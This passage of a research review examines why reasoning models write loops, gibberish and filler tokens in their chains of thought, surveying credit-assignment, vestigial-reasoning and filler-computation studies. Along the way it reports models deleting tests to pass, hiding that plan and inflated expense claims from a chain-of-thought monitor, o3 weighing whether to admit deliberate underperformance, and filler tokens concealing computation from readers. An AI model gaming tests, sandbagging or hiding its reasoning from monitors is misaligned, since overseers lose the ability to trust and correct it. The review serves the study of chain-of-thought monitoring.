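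Hard problems make the noise worse. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains, GRPO gives successes more weight when they are rarer. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, every token in that attempt, including any that appeared by chance, gets an advantage of +2.65.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, looked for such accidents while training Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. They define spurious tokens as tokens that contribute almost nothing to a correct answer but receive a disproportionately large positive update. Improbable tokens are most likely to be spurious where the model was nearly certain of a different token. Where the model is unsure, an improbable token is more often worth trying. Discarding updates from about 0.01% of tokens, all in correct answers, made training more stable and raised scores on six benchmarks by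 an average of 3.73% or 11.49%, depending on the sampling settings. Discarding updates from every improbable token in correct answers was harmful because the model stopped exploring.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Implausible Tokens Get Reinforced*, use a similar test to decide which tokens to distrust. Their risk score for a token with probability $p$ is

$$-\log p - H + \log \alpha$$

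where $H$ is the entropy, the average surprisal the model expects at that point, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the test is. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. If $H$ is 0.1, the token is far more surprising than expected and probably an accident. If $H$ is 4, it is only slightly more surprising than usual. Reducing the positive credit of high-risk tokens improved results for three models on eight benchmarks.

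Lou and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each step of a sequence had its own reward. Giving every step the score of the whole sequence always worked worse than scoring steps separately. The gap was larger when sequences were long, when groups of attempts were small and when few of the available actions were good. All three conditions are common when models train on hard reasoning problems.

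This research supports the claim that shared credit is noisy, but it doesn't establish that training steadily favours useless tokens. The steps in the simulation were independent, so both methods should favour the same actions on average, and the gap between them reflects noise and a weaker signal for each step. The two remedies reduce the credit that suspect tokens get in successes but not their penalties in failures, which steadily pushes the model to avoid those tokens. The higher scores suggest that this pressure helps, but that could be true even if ordinary training were neutral. Both remedies identify suspect tokens by their probability, without checking whether the answer depended on them.

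### Biases in the algorithm

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far a single update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 1% gets no further positive push in that update once it reaches 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% can't hit the limit, because it would have to reach 108%. Clipping can therefore stop positive pushes on rare tokens early, but it never does this to common tokens.

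This bias can change a model's habits even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards assigned at random. Without a bias, such rewards should not change a model's habits in any consistent direction. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A blog summary of *Spurious Rewards* reports that the share of problems for which the model wrote Python code rose from 65% to over 90% regardless of the quality of the reward, although the code was never run. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which strengthens behaviour that was already likely after pretraining.

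The gains in accuracy are disputed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to data contamination, since a model that saw the test problems in pretraining may only need help recalling the answers. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under uninformative rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that this isn't enough to raise scores. Accuracy matters less to the spandrel view than the change in the model's behaviour. The model came to write code more often even though the reward did not favour code.

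Clipping still doesn't explain well how a rare stumble could spread, because it works against rare tokens. It would more readily reinforce a verbal habit the model already had. It could also help prolong a loop, since after several copies of a word the next copy is highly probable.

The original GRPO also has a length bias, because it divides each attempt's update by the number of tokens in the attempt. If a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens has an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.001. If the model adds 1,000 tokens of repetition, the push on each token shrinks to −0.0005. Repetition in a successful attempt dilutes the positive push in the same way. The bias therefore favours useless text only when the attempt is heading for failure, which is also when a stuck model might start to produce such text.

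### Side effects of useful habits

A stumble could also spread because it shares parameters with something useful. Solving a problem often involves copying an earlier result, such as "x = 4", into a later step. If training strengthens a model's general tendency to copy, the model may become more likely to copy a word it has just written. The stumble would then become more common even if the direct pushes on it cancelled exactly. This fits the biological meaning of "spandrel" better than the lucky socks do, because the useless trait results from how a useful one is built. It remains a hypothesis, since none of the work on credit assignment described here traces a repeated word to shared parameters.

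Repetition can also grow by itself. A commenter on 1a3orn's post, ACCount, noted that language models are known to be prone to repetition, so a loop could easily start at random and then get reinforced by accident. This is more plausible because random changes to the odds of repeating can make loops longer on average. For example, if the odds of another copy are 9 to 1 after each copy, a loop contains 10 copies on average. If noise in training is equally likely to double or halve those odds, the average becomes either 19 or 5.5 copies, and the mean of the two is 12.25.

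A length penalty would discourage these by-products, so they should persist most where extra text isn't penalized, or where the side effects of useful training encourage them more strongly than the penalty discourages them.

### Reasoning that has outlived its use

In the LessWrong post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph describes how useless text can spread without luck. Early in training, a pattern of reasoning correlates with high reward, so training reinforces it. Later the model learns to reach the answer without that text but keeps writing it because nothing discourages it. Biddulph had previously expected reinforcement learning to make every token useful.

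In the main example, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve or reject loan applications, rewarding it for following a rule it was never told, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The trained model followed the rule but wrote irrelevant reasoning that didn't mention it. At Biddulph's request, Arditi then forced the model to answer immediately.

| Condition | Decisions that follow the hidden rule |
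|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning first | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, original instructions | 73.6% |
| No reasoning, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the model can do most of the task without writing anything, and attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar format. In support of this, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% when the only change was to stop asking for reasoning that the model couldn't give. But even then, the model got 18.7% of decisions wrong, up from 0.5% with the text. The unfamiliar format may explain the remaining errors, or the text may have helped the model make some of its decisions.

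Arditi and colleagues also tried other hidden rules and recorded which attributes the model mentioned. Training usually made the model mention an attribute more often if mentioning it had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. For example, a model that mentions an applicant's income normally argues for approving people with a high income. That argument led to the wrong answer when the hidden rule was to approve only people with a negative net income. Attempts that ignored income or focused on something else did better, so training favoured them even though they never stated the rule.

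Vestigial reasoning is easier to explain than a pure spandrel because the text once influenced the answer, so training could favour some versions of it. Once the text stops affecting the answer, the average push on it is zero, so training neither favours it nor removes it. A pure spandrel never influenced the answer, so by the same calculation training would never have favoured it on average. In Biddulph's account, the text no longer affects the answer, whereas in Arun Jose's, strange tokens may still help a little by giving the network more rounds of computation.

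Biddulph applies the idea more speculatively to an OpenAI experiment with programming tasks that the model could pass by deleting the tests. When training rewarded only the outcome, the model stated this plan openly and briefly. When a monitor penalised such statements, the model wrote a long attempt at a real solution, then deleted the tests after a vague hint. Biddulph suggests that the long attempt was left over from when the model was trying to solve the problem. In a comment on the post, another researcher described a model that filed reimbursement claims and lost reward if it openly planned to lie. It learned to inflate the amounts after innocent-looking reasoning, and still inflated them when the researcher deleted that reasoning. The comment gives no figures.

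Another commenter doubted that vestigial reasoning would be common on familiar problems if developers reward only the outcome and penalise length heavily. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but worried that the model might respond by packing hidden information into fewer tokens. The idea is also more limited on harder tasks, because a model can't work out a 20-step proof without writing anything, though Biddulph thinks it might do five steps at a time internally and still write out all 20.

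These examples explain why a model might write pages of ordinary but useless reasoning, but not why it would write nonsense. In a comment on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, Biddulph compared o3's strange words to language drift, because repeating a word several times doesn't look efficient or expressive.

### Gibberish in Meta's code model

Meta's *CWM* (2025) gives the clearest report of useless text spreading through reinforcement. Gibberish first became rarer, but it could later spread when successful attempts containing it were reinforced. This happened mainly in software engineering tasks, which allow up to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens, so an attempt can still succeed despite one garbled passage.

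Meta responded by rejecting any attempt that contained a rare token that the model had given a probability below about one in 950,000, and gibberish then stopped increasing. If the increase had come only from side effects of useful training, rejecting these attempts should have made less difference. Direct reinforcement of successful gibberish is therefore a good explanation, although the paper gives no figures for how much gibberish there was or how fast it grew.

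Meta used groups of eight attempts but did not divide updates by the length of each attempt, which rules out GRPO's usual length bias as a cause. Meta also left out the KL penalty, which might have discouraged such improbable text. It applied a length penalty to coding and mathematics problems and phased it out over the first 10,000 steps. The paper describes no such penalty for the software engineering tasks, where gibberish was the biggest problem. This fits the idea that useless text persists when it isn't penalized, but these tasks were also longer, which gave the model more opportunities to go wrong.

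Training on the model's own attempts could have spread gibberish further. Before the final run, Meta repeatedly trained a version of the model on software engineering, collected its successful attempts and used them as examples for the next version. One of the rules of thumb for choosing examples favored long attempts that passed all the hidden tests. Gibberish in such an attempt could have ended up in the examples unless another rule excluded it.

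CWM's gibberish probably differs from o3's loops. Meta describes stretches of improbable tokens, which suggest that the model's output was almost random. A word in a long loop is usually easy to predict from the copies before it, so Meta's filter might have missed "disclaim disclaim disclaim".

### o3's loops and safety training

o3 could get stuck in loops even when it was trying to explain them. nostalgebraist gave it a string of its own favourite odd words, including "marinade", "illusions" and "disclaim", and asked it to think until it understood them. o3 tried ciphers, word lengths and synonyms, then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times. Eventually it broke off and tried a simpler approach, without remarking that it had just produced the kind of text it was analysing. nostalgebraist argued that if those 196 words were doing any computation, they were a very inefficient way to do it.

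If 1a3orn's account is right, such loops should have built up while o3 trained on problems with checkable answers. But Bronson Schoen reported in comments on LessWrong that repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far less common in o3 after its capabilities training but before its safety training. The worst examples from the released model seemed to result directly from the safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought. This surprised Schoen, who had understood from OpenAI that safety training had little effect on legibility.

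The odd vocabulary appeared before safety training. The excerpts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published from the model before that stage include "vantage", "illusions" and "parted", mostly as single words in sentences a reader can partly follow. Their post associates "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" with degenerate reasoning but doesn't report how often loops occurred at each stage of training. The claim about safety training therefore rests partly on forum comments and a few released transcripts, though Schoen had access to many more.

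If Schoen is right, o3's loops are a by-product of training, but the credit assignment that 1a3orn describes is not their main cause. Fine-tuning doesn't compare successful and failed attempts, and it should teach a model to repeat words only if its examples contain such repetition. It might still cause loops indirectly, though this is speculation. If fine-tuning only partly replaces the model's old style with a new one, the model could end up in unfamiliar states where it tends to repeat itself. Counting loops before the fine-tuning, just after it and after any further reinforcement learning would show which stage produced them.

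Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that the exact repetitions probably do nothing, but they disagree about the other strange text. Schoen thinks that some of the same words are useful elsewhere in o3's reasoning, and that deleting "Redwood" or "Myself" there would be a mistake. nostalgebraist sees no clear boundary between useful but obscure text and text that has degenerated into a loop, since o3 often switches between the two. The same word can therefore be a by-product in one passage and meaningful in another, and a test that deletes it everywhere would not distinguish these cases.

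## The view that meaningless tokens can still help the model

Meaningless tokens, such as a run of dots, could help a model without carrying a hidden message. They give the network more positions at which to compute, and this extra computation might help. They might also put distance between the model and a stalled line of reasoning. Some might switch the model into a particular mode, or collect information from earlier text for later tokens to use. The clearest experimental evidence concerns extra computation.

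### More work at once, but no longer chains

The model processes every token, including a dot, through all its layers. At each layer, the computation for a token can use what the layer below computed for that token and for earlier ones. The model can therefore process the question further at the dots between the question and the answer, and use the results at the answer position.

Dots don't let the model carry out a longer series of dependent steps, though. Suppose a network has three layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. It has to start with 7 and, six times in a row, square the number, add 1 and keep the last two digits. The correct sequence is 50, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77. If the network must answer immediately and has no shortcut, its three layers take it only as far as 2. Adding dots after the question, even a hundred of them, gets it no further, because each dot also reaches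 2 only at the top layer, and a later dot has no higher layer that could use that result. If the network writes "2" instead, that token enters at the bottom layer, and the three layers can go on to 5, 26 and 77.

Dots are more useful when the work divides into independent pieces. For example, to tell whether any two of 12 numbers add up to 100, a model has to check 66 pairs. If it can check 10 pairs per layer at each position, it can check them all at once across seven positions, then look for a match at the answer position one layer later.

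For a network with $L$ layers, the options compare as follows:

| Between the question and the answer | Layer computations | Longest chain of dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $L$ | $L$ |
| $k$ filler tokens | $(k+1)L$ | $L$ |
| $k$ tokens of written results | $(k+1)L$ | $(k+1)L$ |

In a 60-layer model, adding 100 dots raises the number of layer computations from 60 to 6,060, but the longest chain of dependent computations is still 60. This is also true if the model writes the dots itself, because each dot fed back as input is the same whatever the model has just computed. To pass a result back through the dots, the model would have to vary something, such as how many it writes.

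Complexity theory defines this limit more exactly. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can take majority votes and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input length. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that an idealised transformer of fixed depth solves exactly these problems when it has enough padding tokens. In their proof, each padding token stands for one way of assigning values to the variables in a logical formula, so a formula with three variables that range over a 12-item input needs 12³, or 1,728, tokens. To reach problems that probably lie outside TC⁰, such as whether a path connects two points in a network, they had to let the model run some of its layers repeatedly, which adds depth.

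London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached a similar result by having each pause token act as a gate or a wire in a circuit, so that two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. They also proved that for any fixed depth, some deeper network can solve problems that the shallower one can't, even if both have a polynomial number of pause tokens. In an experiment, a two-layer network learned to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s when it had pause tokens, and seemed unable to learn this without them. The proofs show what some setting of the weights could compute, but they don't show that ordinary training finds such a setting, and early experiments suggested that it did not.

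### Early experiments with dots

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that replaced the chain of thought with strings of dots of varying length, up to that of the longest chain of thought sampled for the question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered at once.

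Pfau and colleagues then looked for problems on which dots could help. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 items, which contain 220 possible triples, the model was always right with dots but only 66% right without them. That is close to guessing, even though the version without dots had trained for five times as many steps. With dots, the model could work in parallel, adding up one pair at each dot and checking in the next layer for a third item that completes the triple.

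The model needed unusual training to learn to use the dots. Half of its examples contained written reasoning that listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order, a method the model can also carry out with dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When the written reasoning had later steps that depended on earlier results, the model also failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs. Since most human reasoning takes that form, Pfau and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They left open whether larger models would.

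### Recent models gain without special training

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that larger models benefit from filler tokens. He had models answer competition mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler, such as counting, between the problem and the answer. Models from before 2024 did not improve with filler, but Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem had a similar effect.

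Greenblatt later tested questions that chain several facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Redwood Research reports that Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of two-step questions and, with filler, 34% of three-step questions right. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the three-step score was 18% without filler and that adding 300 counting tokens nearly doubled it.

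These gains are modest compared with those from written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), writing out the reasoning raised the accuracy of three models by an average of about 60 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, but by only 3.2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ from Greenblatt's, but the pattern fits the idea that mathematics needs long chains of steps, which a model can extend only by writing down intermediate results.

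In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems with several nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. Each model saw ten solved examples, then had to answer either immediately or after the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows some of the models' accuracy with and without this filler. Opus 4.5's arithmetic score without filler is close to its score in Greenblatt's experiment, but the problems are different.

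| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |

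Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable. The model's interface doesn't let researchers force an immediate answer, and Opus 4.6 wrote out explicit reasoning in about 90% of its outputs. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, which may have left mostly easier problems. The two GPT models have the same limitation.

On multiplication problems, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. This is good evidence that filler helps by giving the model extra computation, because the model can't work on a question while processing tokens that come before it. The gain did not depend on telling the model about the filler, and it was slightly larger (10.2 points) when Opus 4.5 wrote the pauses itself.

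Brauer and colleagues found similar effects in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had gone through reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought reasoning:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | No figure given |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
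| A short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

On problems like the one about Mozart, DeepSeek V3 did best with about 100 to 500 filler items. With far more filler, the gains levelled off and then shrank. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but the model scored about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the content of the filler doesn't matter as long as it isn't disruptive. Baherwani and colleagues found that the choice of filler mattered more, and that the best choice differed between models.

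Repeating the problem may help for another reason. The model processes each token using only the text before it, so if a question follows a long list, its processing of the list can't take the question into account. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy as it processes the second. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and significantly worsened none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops brought no improvement, so in those tests the gain came from the repeated content rather than the extra positions. One of the models was DeepSeek V3, which did gain from dots in Brauer and colleagues' tests. This may be because Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the full stops as irrelevant, whereas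 Brauer and colleagues gave five worked examples that contained filler.

### What the network does at the dots

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have open weights, so Brauer and colleagues could examine their internal states. They used a "logit lens", which translates the network's state at a given layer into the tokens it would predict from there. When the task was to add two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

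To test whether the model uses the numbers that can be read from its states at the dots, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, and copied the states at the dots from the first problem into the second. With 100 dots, the first problem's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might write next, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The model's answer therefore depends partly on what it stores at the dots, although most answers didn't switch.

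On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered at once, but spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This agrees with the theory that filler allows more parallel computation within a single pass through the network but adds no sequential steps, though Brauer and colleagues stress that they compared the patterns visually and on one task. The large gain on the equations also fits the theory, because they need only about four dependent steps, which fit easily into 60 layers.

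Filler tokens such as dots can hide a computation from anyone who reads only the text. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd, and counting filler raised its compliance from 33.5% to 44.5% without reducing its accuracy on the other multiplications. Filler did not significantly improve compliance with more complicated rules. Someone with access to the network may still be able to recover the computation. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases by giving the most prominent tokens from the logit lens to another language model. They had chosen tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, and a plan or a motive would be harder to recover.

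Extra work on the question doesn't explain every gain. Without solved examples, counting raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler's access to all earlier text, the score was still 60.7%. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), long strings of punctuation improved reasoning even when placed before the question, where they had no access to it. That paper attributes the gain to a shift in the activity of the network's first layer, and its method for imitating the shift without extra tokens also improved performance. Filler before the question did little or nothing in the two 2026 studies, so the effect may depend on the model or task.

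### Clearing the context

In these experiments the filler comes before an immediate answer. Filler might have a different benefit for a model that is already reasoning and has got stuck, an idea called the context refresh hypothesis. Language models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text, so a model whose last thousand tokens follow a failed approach is likely to continue with it. 1a3orn doubts that any single token could make a model disregard the earlier text, but the model can write something else until the old approach is 100 or 1,000 tokens back. Training will reinforce such breaks if they lead to more correct answers.

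1a3orn's example is the transcript in which o3 considers whether to admit to deliberate underperformance. After the long run of repeated words, o3 wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and then "Let's step back", and settled the matter. This fits the hypothesis, but the transcript would look the same if o3 had simply escaped a useless loop. A single transcript can't show that o3 would have done worse without the repetition.

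One objection is that the hypothesis treats a model like a tired person. 1a3orn replies that recent text strongly influences models, as it does people, and that poor context is known to make their output worse. A more technical objection is that a transformer can still attend to old text however much filler follows it, although filler can draw some attention away. At one layer of DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found that the answer position gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question without filler, but only 3% to 4% with it. But the filler positions had picked up information from the question and passed it on. If repeated words did the same with a failed line of reasoning, they would preserve it instead of clearing it away.

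One prediction of the hypothesis is that strange tokens should come in large blocks, since one stray word creates almost no distance. A runaway loop would also produce large blocks, so finding them wouldn't show whether the tokens are a useful break or a useless by-product of training.

Removing the blocks should make the model do somewhat worse, or at least lower its chance of solving a problem in one of several attempts. That chance can fall even if average accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model always sticks to its first approach, which always works on half the problems and never on the others. It solves 50% of problems whether it gets one attempt or eight. If the blocks made it vary its approach, so that each attempt at any problem had an independent 50% chance of success, average accuracy would stay at 50%, but at least one of eight attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time.

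1a3orn also expects fewer strange tokens from models that can use tools, because the result of a search or a program interrupts the old pattern anyway. Meta's experience with its code model seems to be evidence against this, since gibberish grew mainly in software engineering tasks, where the model uses tools. But those tasks were also unusually long. A fairer test would be to give one model the same problems with and without tools and count the blocks of strange tokens per thousand tokens of reasoning. 1a3orn did not test any of these predictions.

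### Tokens that set a mode or gather up text

The commenter who suggested that models might use certain words to get into a mathematical frame of mind relied only on introspection. But irrelevant words can change how a model behaves. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B ten solved multiplications, it answered 90.6% of new ones correctly. With a list of animals or fruits as filler, its accuracy fell to about zero because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length. A list of Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points. The animal and fruit lists put the model into a harmful mode, but the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to choose words that put it into a helpful one.

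A token can also serve as a signal merely by being present. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two questions in turn, and a monitor penalised any discussion of the second question in the reasoning about the first. The model learned to write empty text in the first part and got 96.5% of the second questions right. Deleting that text lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy, because the model had learned to rely on having some text in that position, regardless of its content.

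Punctuation might help the model summarise text. The person who suggested mode-setting words wrote in another comment on 1a3orn's post that language models use full stops and commas this way. This is plausible because a full stop comes after the whole sentence and can attend to all of it, so later tokens could attend to the full stop instead of every word. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 show that a dot can hold information that affects the answer. But those dots stood in long runs after a question, and a full stop in ordinary prose may hold much less.

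A token can also attract attention without storing anything useful. Attention weights always add up to 100%, so when no token is relevant to an attention head, the head may put its weight on a token that has little effect on the output, called an attention sink. Heavy attention to a dot or a comma therefore does not by itself show that the token summarises the text.

### The dots in GPT-5's reasoning

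METR's GPT-5 transcripts contain runs of dots, nearly always in blocks of 16, that look like the filler in these experiments. The commenter who described them concluded from their constant length that the dots either weren't used for counting or were used for it in the parts that METR had cut for brevity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had guessed that the model was getting distracted.

The constant length is evidence against a code. If GPT-5 chose freely among 16 possible lengths, each block could convey 4 bits, but a length that never changes conveys nothing. The number of blocks or the spaces between them could still vary, and METR's cuts make that hard to check.

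The constant length of the blocks doesn't rule out extra computation, which requires no variation. But the length may come from the model's vocabulary, which can include long runs of punctuation. If GPT-5 has a token for 16 dots, each block would be one token and would add only one position at which to compute. A model that repeated this token would produce the regular blocks without any plan. Results from a later model, GPT-5.2, are also not encouraging. Counting to 100 changed its scores by only +3.0 and −2.3 points, though that test used another kind of filler and didn't let the model reason in words.

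Even if the dots helped GPT-5, this would not show that it learned to write them because they helped. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 benefit from filler even though no reinforcement learning had taught them to reason in text, so the ability to use filler can evidently arise without training that rewards it.

The experiments also stop the model from writing anything more useful. A model that is free to reason can use the same tokens to write intermediate results, which provide the same extra computation and also allow longer chains of steps. Training should favour dots over intermediate results only when the model has nothing useful to write or loses reward for what it writes. Similarly, the benefit of repeating the prompt almost disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, with five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties. They suggest this is because models often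 begin their reasoning by restating the question.

Baherwani and colleagues came closest to testing whether training produces useful filler. They gave Qwen3-235B examples with many kinds of filler and used reinforcement learning to train it to multiply. Within about 30 steps, the model settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet, but these gave it almost no advantage over using no filler, and none that lasted at test time. The training gave credit directly only to the answer tokens, so it had little influence on the choice of filler, and other models may respond differently. Still, the model came to strongly prefer certain meaningless words without lasting benefit, much as we would expect on the spandrel view.

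## How to tell content-bearing tokens from filler

When "vantage" or a row of dots appears in the middle of a chain of thought, the model's answer may depend on what that text means, only on its presence, or on neither. If only its presence matters, the text is filler that helps, like the counting that raised Opus 4.5's scores. So evidence that the text affects the answer isn't enough to show that it has content.

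Most tests edit the text and measure how the answer changes. Deleting a passage removes both its meaning and the extra positions at which the network can compute. Replacing it with dots removes only the meaning, and paraphrasing it changes only the wording. All these edits also produce text that the model would not have written, which can lower accuracy for unrelated reasons.

### Deleting tokens and steps

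After deleting a passage, a researcher can either keep the text that followed or discard it and let the model continue from the cut. The two methods can give different results. If a researcher deleted o3's long repetition before "Let's step back" but kept the rest, the model would still have its new approach, so its answer should stay the same even if the repetition had prompted that approach. To test the context refresh hypothesis, a researcher has to discard the later text too and let the model continue from the point before the repetition.

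If strange words carry meaning, deleting them should damage the steps that rely on them, whether that meaning arose through efficiency or drift. If the words are a useless by-product, deleting them should do no harm. If they are filler that gives the model extra computation, deleting them should reduce performance slightly.

However, deletion measures how much a token influences what follows, and a token can have a large influence without stating anything important. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) examines tokens at which a model's chance of reaching the right answer suddenly falls. When models continued without such a token, at least one of 64 attempts succeeded in every group of traces tested. This is a lenient measure, since a 10% chance per attempt would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. In one solution, Qwen3-4B made its calculation error at neither of the two cliff tokens, and it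 recovered after writing "But wait".

A step may also matter even if deleting it does no harm, because another step can back it up. For example, a model might work out 17 × 24 by two methods. Deleting either calculation would leave the answer intact, but deleting both would probably cause errors. In a LessWrong post, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish steps that work only in combination from steps that can each support the answer alone. Their "True Thinking Score" therefore combines a test of necessity with a complementary test.

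Plenty of ordinary prose is also unnecessary. *Valid Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) cut token use by 31% to 53% on three benchmarks without losing accuracy, by targeting steps that were valid but unnecessary. To show that strange words are less useful than ordinary ones, a researcher would need to delete the same number of each, separately, from the same chains of thought and compare the losses in accuracy.

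### Jose's study of illegible reasoning

Truncation is a cruder form of deletion: the researcher cuts off a chain of thought at some point and makes the model answer immediately. Arun Jose (2025) used it in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* to test whether models benefit from text that people can't follow.

Jose first measured how common such text was in 14 models. The models answered very hard science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set, without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. GPT-4o graded the chains of thought for illegibility in chunks of about 5,000 characters. R1's reasoning about a chemistry question illustrates the scale.

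| Illegibility score | Words from the excerpt |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how many organic products are formed" |
| 3 | "So unless dimerization occurs." |
| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" |
| 7 | "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" |
| 8 | "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" |

According to Jose, text with an illegibility score above 5 is quite difficult to monitor. Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, but all of them wrote their answers in readable prose. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the distilled models. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegibly, so Jose attributed the change to reinforcement learning.

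Chains of thought usually started out legible and became less so as they went on. Jose doubts that the models were just losing coherence in long texts, because their writing became legible again as soon as they began the answer, and illegibility had little to do with model size. Harder questions also produced more illegible reasoning, even after Jose adjusted for length.

In the truncation test, Jose cut QwQ's chains of thought where the first chunk scored 6 or more, then made the model answer immediately. The post reports 36% more incorrect answers, while a version of the paper's abstract gives a 53% fall in accuracy. These figures can both be right if the 36% is relative to the original errors and the 53% to the original correct answers. For example, if accuracy fell from 40.4% to 19.0%, a 53% drop, errors would rise from 59.6% to 81.0%, a 36% increase. A starting accuracy near 40% is plausible,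 since R1 got 36.6% of its answers fully right in the same study. If errors instead rose by 36 percentage points, the starting accuracy would have been about 68%. Both starting points are only estimates, because the grading allowed partly correct answers.

Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model, then tested whether it was better than legible text. QwQ answered each question 100 times, and Jose compared the legibility of each chain of thought with whether its answer was correct. The average correlation was only 0.061, which would account for less than half a percent of the variation. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others. Some of this spread is expected by chance, because a correlation based on 100 samples has a typical error of about 0.1.

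Illegible attempts did not do better, as they should have if strange text were a more powerful language, so Jose thinks it unlikely that the models were using an efficient code. He adds that the Claude models performed very well with legible reasoning. But the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. If QwQ wrote strangely when it was struggling and the strange text then helped, the two effects could cancel out. In a comment on the post, another researcher described giving QwQ complete chains of thought and letting it answer repeatedly. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after controlling for length.

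### Faulty hosting and failed reproductions

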